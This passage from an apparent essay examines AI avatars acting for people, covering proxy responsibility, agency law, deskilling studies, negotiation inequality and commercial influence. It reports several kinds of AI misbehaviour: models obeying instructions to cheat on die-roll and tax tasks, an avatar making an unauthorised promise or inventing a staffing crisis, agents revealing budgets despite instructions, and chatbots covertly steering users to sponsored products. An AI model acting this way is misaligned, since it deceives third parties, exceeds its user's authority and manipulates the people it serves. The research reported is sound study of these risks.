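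Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Users who complained to their agents often wanted weaker claims, such as calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a consideration the agent had left out. One user couldn't understand the opinion written in their name and asked for something simpler. Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

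Correcting an agent's notes also changed only what it wrote later, not what it had already written in similar discussions. If Ruth's avatar had told twelve meetings that she favoured longer shifts, she would have to find and correct all twelve statements herself. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows as the agent becomes more active, so it is greatest for the people who rely on their agents most.

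### An unused right to correct

It is unclear whether the other 83 users were satisfied. Some may have read their agents' opinions and agreed with them, but others may never have looked, or may not have cared, since nothing depended on the outcome. Low and Duys say in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people have little reason to check an agent when a deliberation won't change anything. People might check more often if the agent were deciding their rent, though Ruth had good reason to check the promise about Sundays and still didn't open the summary.

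When a Habermolt user leaves an opinion unchanged, that is stronger evidence of agreement if she has read it. A user who never looked at the opinion hasn't approved it, even though she could have changed it. To find out whether users agreed with the opinions they had left alone, researchers could show each of them a random sample and ask which they would have signed. If they would have signed nearly all of them, leaving an opinion unchanged would be reasonable evidence of agreement.

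An opinion Ruth hasn't read can still express values she holds and would endorse, so she doesn't lose authorship just by failing to use her right to correct the avatar. But her authorship then depends entirely on how well the avatar predicts her, and the tests with twins give her little reason to rely on that. Low and Duys draw the stronger conclusion that an agent nobody revises stops representing its user and reflects the company that built the model.

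Relying on users to correct the agent also has a weakness, because the agent may have influenced the views they check it against. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whom an agent interviews about banning social media for children under 15. She leans towards a ban if it asks how worried she is about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. She could sincerely approve an opinion based on either conversation. Asking both questions would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide which questions to ask.

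Accurate prediction also doesn't give an agent permission to act. A pollster might know exactly how Ruth will vote, but he can't cast her ballot. Low and Duys accept that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for her. Ruth did permit her avatar to attend her meetings, but what that permission makes her responsible for is a separate question.

### Standing in for someone

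Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in saying that a proxy both "stands for" someone, by representing her, and can "stand in for" her, by acting in her place. The word "cup" stands for a cup but can't stand in for one, because nobody can drink from it. Someone who keeps a woman's place in a queue stands in for her without representing her, so she isn't to blame if he insults the person behind him. An avatar that attends Ruth's meetings in her name does both, so on this account its actions count as hers.

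An avatar's acts count as the person's own only within limits. Sweeney imagines that Bill sends John to a council meeting to vote on his behalf, and John starts a fight there. Bill is responsible for the vote but not for the fight, even if nobody spelled out where John's role ended. The limits of an avatar's role are harder to identify when its instructions are as broad as keeping up with the family.

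The relation also depends on other people recognising it. If John attends for long enough, the council may start to treat him as a member in his own right and forget that he represents Bill. Similarly, after a year of meetings, Ruth's colleagues might think of her avatar as the one who runs the rota, and bring their problems to it even when she is in the building.

The main difficulty is that a proxy often has to act without knowing what the person would want, which Sweeney calls an epistemic gap. Bill may have told John, his proxy, whom to vote for, but not what to do if that candidate is exposed as a fraud on the morning of the vote. A human proxy would use common sense or ask Bill's friends, but an avatar would have to decide by some automated method, and Bill would be responsible for the result.

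Telling avatars to do nothing when they are unsure wouldn't remove the risk. Sweeney argues that an avatar with this rule would be of little use because such gaps are so common, and that people can also be responsible for failing to act. If Ruth's avatar had stayed silent about the Sundays, the ward might have gone without cover. Asking her first would have been better, but that works only when there is time for her to answer.

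Sweeney also suspects that employers might encourage staff to use avatars so they have someone to blame. A hospital whose scheduling software left a ward short of nurses would have to answer for the software. If the same software ran as Ruth's avatar, the hospital could say that Ruth had made the mistake, leaving her with more responsibility and less control than before.

### Who has to keep the promise

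The law has rules for people who act through others. In common-law countries, an agent's act generally binds the principal if the agent had actual authority, which comes from the principal's instructions and what they reasonably imply. Even without actual authority, the agent's apparent authority can bind her, as with the promise to the ward manager. Sending an avatar with her face to meetings where planners agree on shifts could easily suggest that it was allowed to agree to them. Courts developed these rules for human agents, and they may need some changes to apply to software.

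Sweeney doubts that Ruth could escape responsibility by calling the avatar an employee instead of a proxy. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers answer for what their employees do at work. Ruth might be able to recover some of her losses from a human employee or broker who exceeded her instructions. An avatar has no money, so she would have to claim against the company that made it.

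Being liable for the Sundays wouldn't make the promise an expression of Ruth's values, any more than being liable for a dog's bite means the owner wanted it. The legal doctrine of ratification comes closer to authorship. It lets a principal adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, but the principal generally has to know the important facts before the approval counts. If Ruth reads about the Sundays, thinks it over and lets the promise stand, she has made it her own in a way she hadn't before she opened the summary.

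### Instructing a machine to cheat

So far, Ruth has been responsible for things she didn't intend. People can also use a delegate to get something they do intend but would rather not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task in which participants see ten die rolls and report each number. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying.

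One group of the 597 participants reported the numbers themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to state the lie, such as "if the roll is two, report six". Others chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

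| How the person reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote rules for a machine | 75% |
| Chose examples for a machine | 50% |
| Set a goal for a machine | 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as dishonest, so some of the 85% may have thought they were asking for a compromise rather than a lie. But the differences remained when the researchers looked at the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

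The likely explanation is that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to say so explicitly. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked for a false report. Ruth might tell her avatar to get her the best nurses, without asking how. If it invents a staffing crisis, she can say that she didn't know, though she may have suspected it would lie and preferred not to ask. If so, the lie would be more her own than the promise about Sundays was, even though she specified neither.

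AI delegates also refused less often than people did. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions for the die-roll task asked for some cheating, and participants were no more likely to ask it of the model than of the person. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 93% of the machines obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible, compared with only 42% of the human delegates, who would have earned a bonus for obeying. In a game about declaring income for tax, 61% of the machines and 26% of the people obeyed.

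A human secretary who refuses to send a dishonest letter gives her employer a chance to reconsider. If an avatar would send it, the employer loses that chance. But the experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also small (60 cents), and few people would risk their reputation for that amount. Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

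Cheating fell most when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness had much less effect on most models. Köbis and colleagues consider this discouraging, because nobody can write a specific ban for every task. It is more encouraging for an individual principal like Ruth, who could tell her avatar in one sentence not to lie about staffing. If she left that sentence out, she could deserve a good deal of blame for a lie it would probably have prevented, even though she would deserve little credit for a novel her avatar wrote from a single request.

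## Evidence on whether delegation weakens skill and judgment

Ruth can forbid her avatar to lie about staffing only if she foresees that it might. Critics of delegation expect people to get worse at this kind of judgment as avatars take over the tasks that exercise it. Researchers have tested how AI affects people's abilities in classrooms, hospitals and law firms, but nearly always with assistants that help with a single task.

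### What a good test needs

Suppose Ruth lets an avatar negotiate her rent for two years, then negotiates it herself and gets a bad deal. She may always have been a poor negotiator, or rents may have risen everywhere. To attribute the result to the avatar, researchers would need to compare tenants who had used one with similar tenants who had negotiated for themselves, preferably assigning people to the two groups at random. They would then have to take the avatar away and see how both groups managed. Many studies omit that last step and measure only how well people do with AI's help, which can improve while their own ability declines.

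Even on a well-designed test, a poor result can be hard to interpret. Ruth may have lost a skill she once had. Her niece, who has never negotiated, may have failed to acquire it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the research, calls this "never-skilling". Or they may both be able to negotiate but no longer try very hard. Researchers can check for lost skill by testing people before and after they get the AI. They can check for lack of effort by paying people to do well, or by testing them again some days later.

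### Doctors who work without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, looking only at examinations performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

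These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a failure to learn can't explain the result. But the study had no comparison group that continued without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that detection fell more at centres that started with higher rates. Part of that difference may be chance, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will often do worse in the next three.

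Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill so quickly, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues called it "a genuine change in behavior". A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked for her may search the screen less carefully when nothing marks them. That would still be bad for her patients, but she could probably correct it faster than a lost skill.

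A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
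| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found that the group did about as well after they stopped using AI as before they started. However, by then these doctors had gained well over a year of practice, and their patients in the last phase were older and so more likely to have polyps. Either change could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The figures for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors hadn't benefited from the AI, so they may have paid it too little attention to come to depend on it.

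Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. This would reassure people who could put their avatars aside for a month, but it would be less reassuring for someone who uses one every day and has to manage when it fails.

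### Learning a task that AI can do

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had worked alone scored about 67% on average, and those who had used the assistant scored about 50%. The group with the assistant didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

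The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to supervise AI that writes code. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without it learned by having to work out what had gone wrong. Some of those who had the assistant said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention.

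Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers with the assistant and sorted them by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
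| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The AI users who tried to understand the code did about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were very small, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious or able ones may simply have asked more questions. The experiment took about an hour, and no participant's job depended on learning Trio.

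A field experiment in Turkish high schools avoids some of these problems. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that students whose version gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full solutions also did better in practice, but without the loss in the exam. Because the researchers assigned the versions, this is better evidence than the programmers' quiz scores that the kind of help matters.

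Most avatars would be more like the chatbot that gave full solutions. Ruth wants a lower rent, and she faces no exam that would give her a reason to prefer hints. These results also apply more to her niece than to Ruth, because the students and programmers were learning something new.

### Giving up sooner

AI might also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up. The second experiment also used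 fractions, and the third used reading comprehension.

| Final problems, without AI | Solved by people who had used AI | Solved by people who hadn't | Skipped by people who had used AI | Skipped by people who hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

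The first experiment screened out fewer weak solvers from the group with AI than from the group without it. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The difference between the groups in problems solved shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

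In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, but the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes, too soon for an adult to have forgotten fractions. Part of the gap probably reflects practice, because people without AI had just worked through similar problems by themselves. The rest may come from changed expectations. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder than it used to. If so, an avatar that settled disputes overnight could make a week of phone calls to the council feel unbearable to Ruth.

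But participants received the same pay whether or not they solved the problems. Someone who skips a fraction problem when nothing depends on it might still persist in a dispute about her home. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may have worn off by the next day.

### People who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, these students got 63.5% of the questions right, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, they were still about four points ahead and wrote somewhat better essays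 without AI, but both differences could be due to chance.

Students allowed to use AI broke the rules more often on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of their advantage on it. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and did better than the comparison group on both tests. Only 9%, probably fewer than ten people, mainly had it write for them. Their first essays got high marks, but they had no advantage a week later when they wrote without AI.

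Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was positive, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI generally makes people worse at what they use it for. But many of the experiments tested systems that researchers had designed or restricted to help people learn.

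Incentives may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay, and gave both groups the same amount of time. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Whether people use AI to learn or to avoid work may depend on whether they are rewarded for learning or for finishing. People who hand a task to an avatar usually want it finished, so their situation is probably closer to that of the programmers.

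Adults have also kept some benefits of using AI after they stopped using it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without AI, and then asked them follow-up questions without it. They found no sign that using AI had made people do worse, and less educated participants did slightly better if they had used it. But the questions were about the problem participants had just solved, so the result doesn't show that they could have solved a different one without AI.

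A longer trial suggests that the benefit depends on what people can already do. Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms access to an AI drafting tool for three months. According to The Signal, a newsletter on AI, lawyers who had used the tool did better on average in a final task without AI than those who hadn't. Senior lawyers accounted for the improvement. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group. Yao explains that Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Similarly, Ruth might learn from an avatar's bargaining because she could tell a good move from a bad one, while her niece might learn very little.

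A machine can add practice instead of replacing it, as chess computers do. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), whose study Yao discusses, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer takes the opponent's place, and the player still chooses her own moves. An avatar would give Ruth similar practice if it played the letting agent while she rehearsed, but not if it rang the agency for her.

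### Essays, maps and years of practice

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is perhaps the most widely reported study in this field. They divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 83% of them had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups. In a fourth session, some people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain activity was still weaker on some measures than that of people who had practised without tools.

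Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", but the study is poor evidence of lasting harm. Only 18 people came back for the fourth session. Those who had already written three essays unaided had practice at it, so they would probably have had an advantage even if ChatGPT did no damage. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and the inconsistent reporting of the results. Weaker connectivity also need not mean weaker ability, since someone who copies out a text may show less brain activity than someone who composes one and still be able to compose one the next day.

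In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of them and found a steeper decline in those who had used GPS more since the first test. The heavy users didn't report a worse sense of direction, which makes it less likely that they relied on GPS because they were already poor navigators. But the follow-up was very small, and nobody was assigned to use GPS, so something else may have caused the decline.

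The longest study of AI has a similar weakness. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, the ratings of users with stronger signs rose slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Yao suggests that those users had practised with AI instead of letting it replace their practice. But good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, and the change in how people practised didn't coincide closely with the arrival of AI tools.

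### Judgment and self-direction

Most of these tests used tasks with right answers, such as doing sums or spotting polyps. A few studies come closer to testing judgment, and they support Bainbridge's doubts about human monitors. In research that Yao reviews, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving. Doctors who received wrong advice from AI made more wrong diagnoses than doctors who received none, and experience didn't protect them. Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people adopted AI's suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident even after it had made mistakes. These studies show that people supervise AI badly, but most don't show that using AI weakened people's judgment, because they measured people while the AI was still advising them.

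*When AI performs, what remains?* describes a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. But this may be because people who dislike thinking critically use AI more often, which a survey taken at one time can't rule out.

None of the studies described here tested whether people who leave their decisions to AI become worse at running their own lives, such as by finding it harder to set aims, weigh a choice that has no right answer, or keep to a decision under pressure. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had examined how AI use undermines "autonomous thought", and their own experiments used fractions and reading passages. This evidence therefore neither directly supports nor refutes the claim that avatars would erode people's general judgment.

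The experiments could understate the effect of avatars. Programmers with a chatbot still had to read the task and decide what to ask, and Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn even less with agents that require less of them. Ruth doesn't have to do anything in the meetings her avatar attends for her. Most of the experiments also lasted from minutes to weeks, but she might use an avatar for decades.

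These studies could also overstate how much delegation weakens skill. Researchers usually took the AI away and tested people before they had time to readjust, and the Norwegian doctors seem to have done as well after giving up AI as before. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to settle. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, while companies have records of millions of users but can't tell what those users could do without AI.

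For delegation to weaken general judgment, a decline in one activity would also have to spread to others. Liu and colleagues found worse performance in both mathematics and reading, but they tested each participant on the same kind of problem she had just practised. An experiment could test for spread by giving people AI help with fractions and then measuring whether they gave up sooner on a reading passage. Without such evidence, there is little basis for predicting whether delegating her rent negotiations for ten years would make Ruth worse at deciding what to say to her brother.

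## Whose interests avatars serve, and what happens when some are stronger

Ruth could keep all her skills and still get a worse lease through her avatar than she could have had. The letting agency's avatar might be stronger than hers, or the company that runs hers might earn more when she pays more. In either case she would lose influence, possibly without ever finding out.

### An office sale run by agents

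Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of unequal avatars in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office bought and sold their belongings through AI agents for a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

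Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and didn't reveal which one was real until the end. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Agents in the real market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

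In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus, the stronger model, than with Haiku. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a person roughly an eighth of the price. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price differences may be somewhat overstated, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

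Some participants told Claude to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem generous to their colleagues. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether goods sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set.

The participants influenced the results through their choice of goods and prices, but their choice of bargaining style made no measurable difference. The model did make a difference, and the participants neither chose it nor knew which one they had.

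### Losing without noticing

Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither side had done unfairly well. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. An average near 4 could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but people weren't significantly more satisfied with Opus's deals either.

Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. That split could easily be due to chance, though with so few people the survey could also have missed a real preference. An ordinary customer would have even less information than the participants because she would see only one result, so if she got $38 for a broken bike, she would have no reason to suspect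 that she could have got $65.

Participants may also have noticed the difference and not cared. They were volunteers from the company that made both models, trading cheap goods with colleagues and spending money the company had given them. They probably trusted Claude more than most people would, and worried less about a few dollars. Ruth would care more about a £100 difference in her monthly rent. But she would need something to compare her rent with, such as her neighbour's, and comparisons would be harder to find if every tenant's avatar negotiated a different private deal.

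### Weak buyers and weak sellers

For larger purchases, the evidence comes from simulations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI models negotiate over real cars, electronic devices and homes. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side had a weaker model. Sellers with weaker models received about 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them 14% less. Buyers with weaker models paid about 2% more. Homes probably dominate these averages because they cost so much more than the other goods.

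A 2% loss on Ruth's rent of £1,470 a month would be about £350 a year. Weak models also made mistakes that no sensible person would make. The smallest model in the main comparison exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Several models bargained less when they had more to spend. Some told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to, and then paid more than the list price. Ruth told her avatar that she would pay up to £1,500, and a weak avatar might have offered the agency that amount.

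Most of these models are now old, but newer ones differ too. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 models as negotiators. In one set of tests, Doubao 2.0 Pro settled after about two rounds and got 55% of the gain available to the two sides, while Claude Opus 4.6 held out for more than four rounds and got at least 75%. So even as models improve, a capable avatar could lose to a better one.

### The person behind the agent

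People's own differences might matter less if everyone had the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) with the sale of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for it elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. Participants wrote instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Everyone earned more by getting a better price, so differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results.

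The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Participants' personality and demographic characteristics, such as gender, accounted for about 17% of the variation. The agents had no information about these traits, so the traits must have affected the outcomes through the instructions people wrote. Sometimes they had the opposite effect to the one they had in face-to-face bargaining, so a person who did well on her own might do badly through an agent. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

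Their slides also report that better models made little difference, which seems to contradict Project Deal, but the tasks were different. Participants in the car experiment wrote a complete strategy for one kind of deal and could test it, whereas Anthropic's employees gave a short interview about many goods and never saw their agents at work before the market opened. Careful instructions and a stronger model may each make up for the lack of the other. Ruth is more like Anthropic's employees, because she got an avatar to save time and is unlikely to spend an evening testing it on a simulated landlord.

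### Access, quality and numbers

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider problem "agentic inequality", meaning differences in people's power and results that come from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in how good their agents are and how many they have. Access depends on whether companies sell agents in a person's country, whether she can afford and use them, and whether they work in her language.

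An agent's quality depends on its intelligence, speed, and reliability, and on whether it can connect to the bank or booking system it needs. The number of agents also matters because several can try different approaches to a task at once. A landlord with 500 agents could approach every prospective tenant in a city while Ruth's single avatar was reading one lease. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, though extra copies add little if they all work the same way.

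Cheap agents could also narrow existing gaps, since they help most when people can't afford accountants and lawyers. Models have been getting cheaper to run, and Sharp and colleagues think a "good enough" version may suffice for most everyday tasks. They also cite studies in which AI tools helped less experienced workers the most, although those workers were still doing the job themselves.

How much a cheap avatar helps depends partly on whether it has an opponent. Suppose the tenant who speaks little English is owed £600 of her deposit. If she only has to complete a claim form correctly, a cheap avatar may recover all of it, even if other people have better ones. If she has to negotiate with her landlord's avatar, the cheap one might recover £200 and the best one £450. She is still better off than if she had given up, but she gets £250 less than a richer tenant with the best avatar would.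 Kulveit expects companies to have the stronger agents in contests like this.

People with the fewest alternatives are also likely to depend most on their agents. If the service fails for a week, Ruth can ring the letting agency herself, but the other tenant may have nobody else to speak for her.

### What a provider might earn

The discussion so far has assumed that each avatar tries to do its best for its user. But most people will get their avatar from a company, which can make money from it by charging a subscription, selling advertising, taking a commission on purchases, or using what it learns about the person. An agent may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers, which Stocker and Lehr (2025) call "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

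OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and expanded them to 31 European markets in August, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). The latter also cites research finding that popular assistants had shared consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok. An advertisement beside an answer needn't affect the answer, but a company that sells advertisements has a reason to let advertisers pay to influence its answers too.

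Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a chatbot could steer people if its operator wanted it to. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose an ebook to keep, and randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, while others talked to a chatbot.

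| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels and a warning made people better at spotting the promotion, but didn't significantly reduce how often they chose a sponsored book.

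Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. On Christman's account of autonomy, this is some evidence that the choices were people's own, since most people who had kept their books didn't reject them after learning how the chatbot had steered them. But keeping the book doesn't show that they accepted the steering, because someone could resent it and still prefer a book to a dollar.

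These chatbots still had to talk people into a choice, but Ruth's avatar could order the sponsored broadband without persuading her. A provider could also act more subtly, by influencing what the avatar knows about her. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that a provider could have an assistant ask mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. If the avatar asks Ruth how fast she wants her broadband, but never how much she minds a two-year contract, it can follow her answers faithfully and still pick the wrong offer. An inspector who checked only how it ranked the offers would miss the problem.

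Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* discusses earlier research in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their operator nudged them towards it. A short request from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations to about a fiftieth of its previous level, on average, in ten open-weight models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But the user has to be in the conversation to make such a request and read the reply, and people use avatars to avoid taking part in these conversations themselves.

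A conflict of interest can matter even if the avatar always picks the best broadband. A buyer's solicitor who secretly takes a commission from the seller has betrayed the buyer, even if the house is a bargain. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies this rule to companies that profit from keeping people engaged with their assistants. It argues that correcting one bad behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the company still has the same interest when it makes its next decision. This argument seems to apply to Ruth too, since she can't inspect each decision and has to rely on the company's reasons for treating her well.

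### Depending on a kindly provider

Suppose Ruth's provider sells no advertising, takes no commission, and runs her avatar exactly as she would want for ten years. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, she could still be less free than she seems.

Pettit starts from a Roman example in an interview with Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. A slave with a gentle and gullible master might do as he liked nearly all the time, but only because his master let him. The Romans considered him unfree. Pettit calls the master's power domination. By his definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain of her choices, even if he never does.

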